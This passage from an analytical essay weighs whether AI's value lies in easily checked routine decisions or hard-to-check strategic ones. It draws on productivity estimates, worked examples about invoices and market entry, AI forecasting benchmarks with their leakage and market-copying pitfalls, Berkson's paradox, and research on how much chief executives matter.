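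Barnett replied to readers that he and Erdil were comparing effects on output, and had not claimed that technological progress was unimportant. Progress also depends on much work outside research, such as building laboratories and distributing new technology. This helps explain where cures come from, but not how much they are worth. The case for science is considerably stronger if we measure value in welfare rather than money. But that helps the critics less when the results can be verified, as when a clinical trial eventually shows whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer.

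The third objection concerns AI research that produces better AI researchers, who then do still better research. Erdil and Barnett consider runaway progress about as likely as not if research needs only researchers. But they think it also needs experiments, which use computing power. For comparison, they cite an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. This number describes how easily one input can replace another, and below 1 the scarcer input limits what the other can achieve. If researchers and computing power matter equally and have the same elasticity, an unlimited supply of AI researchers using a fixed number of computers could raise research output by at most

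2^(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 5 times

They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself. If it is 1 or more, there would be no such limit. Critics add that AI could help design better chips, and that companies have strong reasons to automate AI research early because researchers are expensive and most failed experiments do little harm.

Erdil and Barnett expected AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it could take over research, because research requires many kinds of skill. They judged that a medical scientist could do only six of 14 typical tasks by abstract reasoning alone. But AI research doesn't require lab work such as handling tissue samples, and automated researchers at Anthropic have since fixed known safety failures. AI can evidently do some research well before it can do most ordinary jobs.

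### Acemoglu's easy and hard tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu made an early estimate of AI's broad effects in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 working paper that appeared in a journal in 2025. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average saving on each:

4.6 percent of tasks × 14.4 percent saved ≈ 0.66 percent

This is the most he expected AI to add to total factor productivity over the decade. He argued that even this could be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn.

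In his terms, a task is easy if it has a reliable measure of success and a simple link between action and result, as boiling an egg does. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard, because the right answer depends on the patient's circumstances and there may be no objective measure of whether the doctor chose well. An AI then has to learn by imitating doctors, and may do no better than an average one. Allowing for hard tasks reduced his estimate to less than 0.53 percent.

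Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks is close to Wei's law, and it supports the view that AI's early gains will come from work that is easy to check. But it doesn't show that hard tasks matter less. He expects small gains from them because he doubts that AI will do them well. A better diagnosis could still be worth a great deal to the patient.

His estimate is also old for this field. He took his savings figures from two studies of early language models and left out any new scientific discoveries. Later data on what companies and the whole economy have gained from AI could, in principle, show whether he was too pessimistic.

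### What companies report, and what the economy shows

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, and 80 percent of respondents said it made them personally more productive. Only 37 percent said it had raised their organisation's operating profit at all, about the same as a year earlier, and 6 percent both attributed at least 5 percent of profit to AI and described its effect as significant.

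Companies most often use AI agents at scale in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. But survey respondents most often reported savings from AI in supply chains, service operations and manufacturing. About 41 percent of those whose organisations used AI in supply chains said it had reduced costs there, compared with about 31 percent for strategy and corporate finance.

This gap is in the direction Acemoglu would expect, though it isn't large. It is also weak evidence on whether AI makes better strategic choices. A strategy department can cut its costs by using AI to write presentations, even if its advice is no better than before. Respondents were also reporting their own impressions, and savings are easier to notice in a warehouse that counts every parcel than in a strategy department.

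AI has replaced labour more slowly than companies expected. In 2025, 32 percent of survey respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent said it had. Erdil and Barnett may still be right that most of the value will eventually come from ordinary work, but that work has not yet produced gains on the scale they describe.

National figures are harder to interpret. US labour productivity outside farming rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. That increase of 0.7 percentage points is about ten times the yearly gain that Acemoglu predicted. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT, and labour productivity also rises when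 companies buy more equipment. Hiring Lab's *Q2 Productivity and Costs Release* (2026) lists greater efficiency, better use of existing workers and early effects of AI as possible causes of the recent growth, without separating them.

A gain as small as Acemoglu's would be almost impossible to see in these figures. Statisticians revised annualised growth for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, a change about ten times as large as his yearly gain. The quarterly figures also vary widely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a first estimate of 4.9 percent for the third quarter of 2025. The data therefore don't rule out his estimate or a considerably larger one.

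### Ten million invoices and one strategic choice

Even if routine and strategic decisions were worth the same in total, a company could check one kind better than the other. For example, a large company might gain $20 million by delegating ten million invoice decisions at a gain of $2 each, or have an expected gain of $20 million from delegating one strategic choice.

The $2 might be the $3 of a clerk's time that the AI saves on each invoice, minus an average of $1 for mistakes. On 5 percent of invoices, the AI makes a mistake that the clerk would have avoided, and each mistake costs $20.

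The company can measure the error rate by checking a random sample of 1,000 invoices against contracts and delivery records. If 5 percent of them are wrong, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

The true error rate is then probably between 3.6 and 6.4 percent, which puts the total gain between about $17 million and $23 million. At $5 per check, the sample costs $5,000. The AI would stop being worth using at an error rate of 15 percent, and the sample is large enough to rule that out.

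The company can't do this with the strategic choice, because there is only one. If the choice is which country to expand into, directors can review the AI's reasoning and later see how much money the new business makes. They can't see what the company would have made in another country, and a recession or a new competitor could easily change profits by more than $20 million. So although the two options have the same expected gain, the company can be fairly confident of receiving it only from the routine tasks.

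### Routine work that is still hard to check

A random sample is much worse at finding rare, costly errors. Suppose one invoice in 100,000 is a $500,000 fraud that a clerk would have caught but the AI approves. The ten million invoices would include 100 such frauds, costing $50 million in total, which is more than the AI saves. A sample of 1,000 invoices would have about a 1 percent chance of including at least one of them.

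The company could deal with this by checking every large invoice. If 20,000 invoices were for more than $100,000, checking them all at $5 each would cost only $100,000. It would also need to keep sampling the smaller ones, because a supplier might discover wording that the AI always approves. Every copy of the AI could make that mistake at once, whereas a clerk who made it might be one of hundreds.

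Other routine decisions can't be checked against a contract or a delivery record. A teacher decides many times a day which pupil to help, and the effects may take years to appear and be impossible to separate from everything else in the child's life. A care worker has to judge whether an elderly man is unusually tired or just slept badly. These decisions are frequent and each has modest stakes, but they would be much harder for a company to check than invoices. Even if most of AI's value comes from routine work, some of that work may be hard to verify.

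### When a few tasks hold up the rest

Erdil and Barnett's argument about AI research also poses a problem for their own position. If a shortage of computing power can limit progress however many researchers there are, the need for a few human judgments might limit an economy full of automated office work. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review Erdil wrote with Tamay Besiroglu, similarly argues that when tasks complement each other, as engines and car bodies do, the last tasks AI takes over are substantially more valuable than the earlier ones.

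The economist Charles Jones calls such tasks "weak links". Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) explains that in Jones's model, machines take over about 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, people would still do half of today's human tasks after about 34 years. The model also uses an elasticity of substitution of only 0.2, which makes the remaining tasks very strong bottlenecks.

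The table applies that elasticity to an economy of equally important tasks, some of which AI can do in unlimited amounts. Output starts at 1.

| Share of tasks AI does | Output if displaced workers can't do the remaining tasks | Output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 18 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 316 |

If displaced workers can't do the remaining tasks, automating the first half of all tasks raises output by only 19 percent, while going from 90 to 99 percent of tasks automated raises it by another 78 percent. This supports the critics if the last tasks are strategic judgments, because delegating the most checkable work first would then bring the smallest gains first, even though every task was equally important at the start.

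Output rises much more if displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. This is plausible if those tasks are nursing or roof repair, but less so if they are corporate strategy, since a company with ten times as many directors wouldn't get ten times as much good judgment.

However, many bottlenecks may have little to do with judgment. Erdil and Barnett list preparing tissue samples and using microscopes among the medical scientists' tasks that need more than abstract reasoning. Such work may be slow to automate because it requires capable robots, but a supervisor can often check it easily.

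In the McKinsey survey, far more people reported personal gains than higher company profits, which is consistent with bottlenecks. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents whose organisations gained most from AI said they had fundamentally redesigned how work was done, compared with a quarter of the others. But the first group had only 92 people, and their organisations also tended to spend more on AI.

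Some doubt that weak links will hold back growth for long. Bayesian Investor expects AI to be general enough to do the weak-link tasks too, after which it won't matter how much they limited everything else. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

These replies may persuade someone worried about slow growth, but they don't fully answer the critics. If growth takes off only when AI does the last tasks, and some of those are judgments that nobody can check, people would have to delegate those judgments to get that growth.

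The value of delegating a decision to AI depends on whether human judgment is too slow or too poor. A company that chooses a new market once every five years doesn't need an AI to choose faster. But if its AI drafts 500 product proposals a year and the directors have time to consider only 50, their attention becomes the bottleneck. They could ease this by letting the AI discard proposals that fail measurable tests of cost or safety, and still choose among the rest themselves.

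## The case that forecasting records can test strategic judgment

A company that chooses a new market once every five years will never make enough such choices to show whether its strategist is any good. But the strategist's advice depends on predictions about customers, rivals and regulators, many of which can be checked within months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out that anyone who makes a decision is implicitly forecasting what will happen. If a strategist, human or AI, has to state those forecasts as probabilities, the company can score them and build a track record long before it knows how the strategy turned out.

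Scoring such proxy questions answers critics who say that nobody can check strategic decisions in time, but only if the questions are closely tied to the decision and good scores come from good judgment.

### Scoring a probability

The most common measure is the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

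Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting exactly the probability she believes. Suppose she believes an event is 70 percent likely. Reporting 70 percent gives her an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Saying 100 percent to sound decisive would give her 0.30, and hedging at 50 percent would give her 0.25. Counting correct calls gives her no such reason to be honest because, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) notes, forecasts of 55 and 95 percent count as the same call.

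A good score requires both calibration and resolution. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. They have resolution if they separate the events that happen from those that don't. Suppose half of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 50 percent every time has perfect calibration and no resolution, and scores 0.25. Another says 80 percent for 50 of the events, of which 40 happen, and 20 percent for the rest, of which 10 happen. She is equally well calibrated, but her resolution brings her score down to 0.16.

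Calibration alone can favour the less useful forecaster. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the winner, and 0.5 percent to each of the others. Her calibration is worse, but her forecast is clearly more useful. The Brier score, on which lower is better, ranks them correctly, giving her about 0.0085 and the first forecaster about 0.0099.

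### Five questions about entering a market

Suppose a German electric bicycle maker is deciding whether to start selling in Brazil. It could ask its strategist these five questions, all of which will have answers within six months.

| Question | What good forecasts would reveal | What they would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Will Brazil raise its import tariff on electric bicycles? | Whether she understands a major cost | Whether Brazilians want the bicycles |
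| Will sales of electric bicycles in Brazil be at least 20 percent higher than a year earlier? | Whether she can judge demand | Whether this company can win customers |
| If we enter, will at least two of the five largest retail chains stock our bicycles? | Whether she understands the retailers | Whether the bicycles will sell at a profit |
| If we enter, will the market leader cut its prices by 10 percent or more? | Whether she can anticipate rivals | Whether our entry caused the cut, or how long it will last |
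| If we stay out, will our main European rival enter? | Whether she understands the risk of waiting | Whether we could still succeed after the rival |

One answer to each question would reveal very little, so the company would need to ask many similar questions about other products and countries. It would also have to discard some forecasts, because it can't score the last question if it enters Brazil, and it can't score the third or fourth if it stays out.

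A correct conditional forecast can also mislead the board. Suppose demand is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the board plans to run a small trial before deciding. It will enter 80 percent of the time if demand is strong and 20 percent of the time if demand is weak. After entering, the company would meet its sales target 60 percent of the time with strong demand and 20 percent with weak demand. The correct answer to "If we enter, will we meet our target?" is then

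0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

But if the board skipped the trial and entered today, the chance would be only 40 percent. The 52 percent forecast is higher because the board is more likely to enter when demand is strong. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives an election example of the same problem. A bad economy may help the opposition win and then continue after the election, so a forecast of the economy after an opposition victory doesn't show how the victory would affect the economy.

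AI may be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found a significant gap about a year before that post. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best humans. FRI is now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

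Some real-world evidence is encouraging. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) compared AI forecasts with the effects economists had measured in studies. The forecasts did well against simple rules such as always predicting no effect. Such effects are closer to what a board wants to know, though a board can rarely find a study of its own decision.

Even perfect forecasts would not test all of a strategist's job. Somebody has to think of Brazil in the first place, notice which uncertainties matter and decide how much risk the company should take. AI can help with some of this. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says the most advanced models can write their own questions about the future. But a Brier score would not measure whether those were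 the right questions to ask.

### How well AI forecasts in late 2026

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Metaculus is a forecasting website, and the cup covers events up to four months ahead. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

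The cup has hundreds of entrants but only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring and an AI came third. Partway through the summer contest, only two of the people in the spring top ten were there again, and one of the leading spring bots had fallen to 40th.

A more careful comparison came from a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026, which pitted a team of the best bots against ten professional forecasters on 99 questions about events between January and May. The bots finished 1.25 points behind, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, they had been 20 points behind. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithms of the probabilities, so on a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave the correct answer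 a 60 percent chance, the earlier gap is roughly equivalent to the bots giving it 49 percent, and the later gap to their giving it 59.3 percent.

That is a remarkable improvement, but 99 questions are too few to show who is better. If scores vary as much as they did in this tournament, an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would require about 1,300 questions. Individually, nine of the ten professionals also beat every bot.

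ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half are template questions about data such as share prices. FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model in its sample had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It also ranked above them on market questions for the first time.

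However, the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and never updated them. FRI adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024, although research shows that teams do better. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. FRI plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

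The table gives the main results. The market-question scores are from August 2026 and use an index where higher is better. The US Federal Reserve test comes from the *Financial Times*. The AIA Forecaster is another AI system.

| Test | Questions | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | About 50 | Up to four months | AI first, second and fifth |
| Metaculus bots against professionals, spring 2026 | 99 | Weeks to months | Bots 1.25 points behind, within the margin of error |
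| ForecastBench market questions | 57 for superforecasters, many more for AI | Varies | Cassi 76.6, superforecasters 75.6 |
| Federal Reserve interest rates | At most 14 decisions | The next decision | AI level with the market |
| AIA Forecaster on live markets, August 2025 | 64 | Days to weeks | Too few questions to separate AI from the market |

Some people have also made money by betting with AI. One developer at the company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, had gained 6 percent on a $100,000 portfolio since June. Profit is a demanding test, because a bettor who agrees with the market gains nothing. But these results may not be typical, since people who lost money are unlikely to tell reporters. Alexander also attributes much of the profit to speed, since AI can search hundreds of markets for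 small mistakes before anyone else corrects them. Finding small mistakes quickly is less useful to a company choosing which country to enter.

### When answers leak into the test

The fairest way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. Researchers who want faster results often run a backtest, in which they give an AI information up to some past date and ask what happened next. But the AI may already know the answer or be able to work it out.

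The choice of questions can give answers away. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in 2025 that includes a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question had already resolved by 2025 can rule out "yes". They found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10 percent in another were trivial for a similar reason.

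Search engines leak answers too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020, they got pages about American politics, though few people connected that date with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A model's training data may also include events after its official cutoff date. Telling the model to ignore that information doesn't fix this. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research and other work, cites an experiment that found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores when models only simulated ignorance of the outcomes.

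A small leak of answers can change the ranking. In one backtest, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111, where lower is better. An AI exactly as good as the superforecasters would also score about 0.108 if it knew the answers to 3 percent of the questions. The developers found leaks in 1.65 percent of search results. The share of questions affected may differ, but such a narrow win is weak evidence that the AI was better.

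Leaks are especially hard to rule out in economics, where there are few outcomes to test. A model given a Federal Reserve statement from 2021 may have learned from its training data that inflation was about to rise. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) finds that a single year contains too few mixed outcomes to show whether a model has memorized individual quarters. The *Financial Times* used controls for leaks in its test, but even with no leaks, the test would have contained only about a dozen decisions.

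### Easy questions and lucky bets

A Brier score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Someone who always gives a 5 percent chance to events that happen 5 percent of the time will score about 0.05 without knowing anything about the individual cases. A score of 0.05 on events as uncertain as a coin toss would be extraordinary.

A short horizon can also make forecasting easier. *Hindcast* (2026) replays old prediction markets and cuts off the AI's information one day before each market closes. By then, much of what a strategist would have had to predict may already be in the news. And a good record over a few months may not show that a forecaster can predict events years ahead.

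Other question sets cover a narrow range of topics. Half of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues counted came from a single database of armed conflicts. A forecaster can therefore score well on average and still be weak in the field a company cares about. Alexander reports that in early summer 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. In September OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. One miss doesn't prove the forecasters were badly calibrated, since events with a 5 percent chance do sometimes happen, but Alexander says they have underestimated AI progress every year.

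Contests create a further problem because a forecaster can improve her chance of winning by being dishonest. Suppose the answers to 30 questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50 percent each time and scores 0.25. A gambler who assumes one party will win scores 0 if he is right and 1 if he is wrong. His expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as hers, but he has an even chance of beating her. In a contest with many such gamblers, one of them will probably finish first, even though honesty gives the best Brier score on average. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess can't determine the result.

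### Copying the market price

ForecastBench's main tournament shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, so an AI can do well by repeating what other people think. Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. According to its own explanation, the AI in the *Financial Times* test relied heavily on market-based trackers.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of more than 400,000 ForecastBench forecasts, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. None clearly beat it after a correction for testing so many entries. The comparison is a little harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, while the price in the prompt was ten days older. But about 75 percent of the entries on the public leaderboard would have done at least as well by submitting the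 older price unchanged.

The best evidence of independent skill is for Cassi and the superforecasters, who both appear to have beaten the market when Dominus tests them on their own. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 market questions, against the market's 0.100. They had seen market prices too, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean that a forecaster just copied the market.

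The more worrying result for a company comes from ForecastBench's own simple models, which answered the same questions with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 on the benchmark's index with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 they would have got by always answering 50 percent. These models lacked the search tools of the best systems, but the drop matters because there is no market price for questions such as whether a Brazilian retailer will stock a particular company's bicycles.

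The company could find out how well an AI forecasts without a public price to copy by writing 200 questions about its own business. It would collect sealed answers from the AI and from its managers, then wait six months. The outcomes wouldn't exist yet, so they couldn't leak. If scores varied as much as they did in the Metaculus tournament, the company would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about three points. The AI's forecasts would probably cost little. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast that takes them a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars. The managers would have to keep the AI's forecasts from the sales team, who might give up on a retailer if they learned that the AI expected it to refuse.

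## Does the link between value and difficulty of checking survive selection effects?

The case against delegating the most checkable work first depends on valuable decisions being hard to check in general, and examples can't establish that. Someone asked to name important decisions will probably name strategy, research direction and public policy, because people still make these decisions and argue about them. Few would name routing telephone calls, which machines took over long ago. If machines have already taken over the valuable decisions that were easy to check, the valuable decisions left to people will seem to support that case even if value and difficulty of checking were never linked.

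### How automation can create the link

Suppose an organisation makes 100 decisions, with 25 in each combination of high or low value and easy or hard to check. It automates 30 of the easy-to-check ones, 20 high-value and 10 low-value, because it prefers to automate where it gains most.

| | Easy, before | Hard, before | Easy, after | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High value | 25 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
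| Low value | 25 | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| Share with high value | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Before automation, there is no link between a decision's value and how hard it is to check. Afterwards, 25 percent of the remaining easy-to-check decisions are high-value, compared with 50 percent of the hard-to-check ones. Someone who studied only the work people still do would find that 25 of the 30 high-value decisions were hard to check, even though no decision had become more valuable or harder to check.

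Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who showed in 1946 that two unrelated diseases can appear related among hospital patients. Suppose a town has 10,000 people, 10 percent have diabetes, 10 percent have gallstones, and neither disease affects the chance of having the other. If the hospital admits everyone who has either disease and nobody else, it will have 1,900 patients. Only 10 percent of the diabetic patients have gallstones, but all the other patients do, since they would not be in hospital otherwise. A doctor who saw only these patients might think diabetes prevents gallstones. In the same way, a decision tends to stay with people if it is hard to check or isn't worth much to automate, so the valuable decisions that stay are mostly hard to check.

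This happens only if the organisation considers both value and ease of checking. If it had ignored value and automated 15 high-value and 15 low-value decisions from the easy-to-check half, 50 percent of the remaining decisions in that half would still be high-value.

The link can therefore be false across all decisions but true among those left to delegate. An organisation choosing what to delegate next would have only five high-value decisions left that were easy to check, so the critics would be right about its next step. But they would be wrong to say that starting with checkable work had left most of the value untouched for no gain, because it would already have automated 20 of its 50 high-value decisions.

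### How much work AI has removed so far

Selection this strong requires a lot of automation. In the example, 60 percent of the easy decisions have been automated. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers four times between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones the worker did and which ones generative AI helped with. About two in five tasks had adoption rates above 20 percent, and none had a rate above 70 percent.

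Using AI for help also falls well short of delegating a decision to it. If AI had taken over only six of the 50 easy decisions, four of high value and two of low value, 48 percent of the remaining easy ones would be high-value, almost the same as the 50 percent for hard decisions.

Workers have also not consistently started with the work that is easiest to check. Bick and colleagues found the highest AI adoption in management and professional jobs, and in tasks like interpreting data and writing. Clerical workers used AI less than earlier predictions implied, possibly because of data privacy rules.

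Researchers found the correlations between pay and Jaques's time-span decades before generative AI, so it can't explain them. But selection could still be important, because older technology has had much longer to remove checkable work.

Evidence from today's labour market is more exposed to selection effects. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) report a pay premium for evaluation work that requires a lot of judgment and is hard to reduce to rules. Their data cover more than 1,000 professionals on one platform, micro1. They argue that once AI models can solve the easier questions in a benchmark, only the hardest ones still distinguish between models, and few experts can write those. The experts' high pay may therefore reflect which work is left after AI has mastered the rest. The same caution applies to Catalini and colleagues' prediction that pay will follow whatever people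 can't measure.

### Causes that don't depend on selection

There are also reasons to expect a link among all decisions. One is that far-reaching consequences often take a long time to appear. A new tariff affects thousands of companies, which may need years to find other suppliers or build new factories. The tariff matters because its effects spread so far, which is also why they take so long to appear.

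But some decisions with wide consequences get quick feedback. A controller who balances supply and demand on a power grid can affect millions of people, and instruments show within seconds whether the grid is stable. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, rate how feasible it would be to train AI for each occupation through reinforcement learning. Power dispatchers, nuclear reactor operators and air traffic controllers score highly because their work has verifiable outcomes and immediate feedback. This feedback is less informative about rare emergencies, though, since a controller could keep a grid stable for years while leaving it vulnerable to an unusual storm.

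Important decisions can also be hard to check because they are rare. A company that merges with its largest rival does so only once, and it cannot observe how it would have done had it stayed independent.

Chance events sometimes make a comparison possible. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) measured what happened to companies when their chief executives went into hospital. The data covered nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish firms, according to the business school INSEAD. The absences had a significant effect on profitability and investment, while those of other senior executives had no similar effect. This is good evidence that chief executives matter, but it comes from pooling many firms, so it wouldn't show whether a particular chief executive was right to approve a merger.

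Finally, people often disagree about the goals of important decisions, such as whether a tax reform should prioritize growth or equality. Large decisions affect more people, so there are more people to disagree.

The decision to eradicate smallpox is a counterexample, because it was one of the most valuable public health decisions ever made and its success could be judged by whether anyone still caught the disease. The last natural case was in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

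Low-value work can also be hard to check, as when colleagues argue for weeks about the colour of a logo. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates how new a task is from how easily a computer can check it, and finds examples of every combination. For example, a new algorithm may come with tests that check it automatically, while a person has to review a standard report.

These causes make a modest link among all decisions plausible, but selection could make it look much stronger. Suppose that, before any automation, 60 percent of the hard decisions and 40 percent of the easy ones were high-value. If the organisation then automated 80 percent of its high-value easy decisions and 40 percent of its low-value easy ones, as in the first example, only 18 percent of the remaining easy decisions would be high-value. The gap would grow from 20 to 42 percentage points, and less than half of the larger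 gap would reflect a link among all decisions.

### A decision can matter without AI improving it

Even if important decisions are harder to check, they may not be the most valuable ones to delegate. The value of delegating is the marginal value of AI, which is what it would add to what people already achieve. This differs from the average value of a person's decisions, which reflects what those decisions contribute as a whole.

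Suppose good product choices are worth up to $100 million to a company, and good delivery routes up to $10 million. Managers already achieve 90 percent of the possible value from products but only 60 percent from routes. An AI that achieved 91 percent on products and 95 percent on routes would add $1 million from products and $3.5 million from routes. The company would therefore gain more by delegating route planning, even though product choices matter more to it overall.

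Even the average value of chief executives is hard to measure. Quigley et al. (2021) define the "CEO effect" as the share of the variance in company performance attributable to differences between chief executives, after accounting for the company's circumstances. Researchers typically estimate it from 15 to 20 years of data on many companies (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015).

Estimates of how much chief executives matter vary widely. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance*, defend the view that chief executives matter and put the most common estimates near 15 percent. A study excerpted in Eagle Talon Partners' *The CEO Effect on Firm Performance* attributes to chief executives about 38 percent of the variance in return on assets, which is a company's profit as a percentage of the value of what it owns. Fitza (2017), in *How much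 do CEOs really matter?*, argues that the measured effect is mostly due to chance.

Fitza worries that chief executives' average tenure of about four years may be too short for good and bad luck to even out (Carrier Management, 2015). Even if profits were pure luck, the four-year averages of different chief executives would differ. With many chief executives, those differences would account for about 25 percent of the variance in yearly profits, so anyone who didn't correct for luck would find a CEO effect of that size when the true effect was zero.

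Quigley and Graffin repeated Fitza's analysis and concluded that his method substantially overstates the role of chance. Fitza replied that more advanced methods don't remove the problem. Quigley and Graffin also acknowledged that this research is based on associations, which don't necessarily show that chief executives caused the differences.

The disagreement matters a good deal in money. Consider a company with $1 billion in assets, in an economy where return on assets has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If chief executives explain 15 percent of the variance, replacing an average one with one who is a standard deviation better would raise the return by

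√0.15 × 10 ≈ 3.9 percentage points

This is worth about $39 million a year. The gain is about $62 million if chief executives explain 38 percent, and about $14 million if they explain only 2 percent. An AI as good as the better chief executive would bring a gain of this size only if it replaced an average chief executive.

These figures give the critics some support, because the potential gain is large and hard to detect. If luck moves the company's return by 7 points in a typical year, it will still move the four-year average by about 3.5 points, nearly as much as the 3.9 points the better chief executive adds. A board would find it hard to tell her from an average chief executive.

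The hospital study avoids some of these problems because it compares results under the same chief executive. Bennedsen and colleagues found larger effects in growing firms, family-controlled firms and firms that rely heavily on skilled people. But the study measures what a firm loses when its chief executive is away, and a firm could lose a lot without her yet gain nothing from replacing her with an AI.

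### What data would settle the question

A good test would start with a random sample of decisions from before automation, including those that machines have since taken over. One group of raters would estimate how much better each result would be if an AI made the decision. Another group would judge how much a check would cost, how long it would take and how often it would be wrong. The second group shouldn't see the first group's estimates, because someone who knows a decision is important may assume it is also hard to check.

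Part of the link between value and difficulty of checking can come from how tasks are scored. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), an older score called "suitability for machine learning" combines 23 factors with equal weights and treats low-stakes tasks as more suitable for machines. Two equally checkable tasks can therefore get different scores because one has higher stakes.

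Estimates of value would be least reliable for the decisions that are hardest to check. Researchers could reduce this problem by sampling old decisions from company and government archives, where some of the results are now known. They would have to hide those results from the people judging how hard each decision was to check.

Gan's *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) is a partial template for such a study. Gan used a language model to score 19,265 tasks from the November 2021 version of O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which predates ChatGPT by a year. The scores measure how far a task involves producing something rather than judging whether it is right. Gan didn't give the model the job titles, so they couldn't influence the scores.

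Four people also scored 200 of the tasks on a scale of 0 to 100. Any two of them differed by about 24 points on average, but the mean of all four was fairly reliable, and the model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with that mean. If ratings of value and difficulty were as reliable as the four-person mean, researchers would need about 1,000 decisions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. With only one rater for value and one for difficulty, they would need about 2,700.

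We can't answer the question from Gan's scores alone, because work that involves judgment isn't necessarily hard to check. Proofreading, for example, is largely judgment, but a second reader can check it easily.

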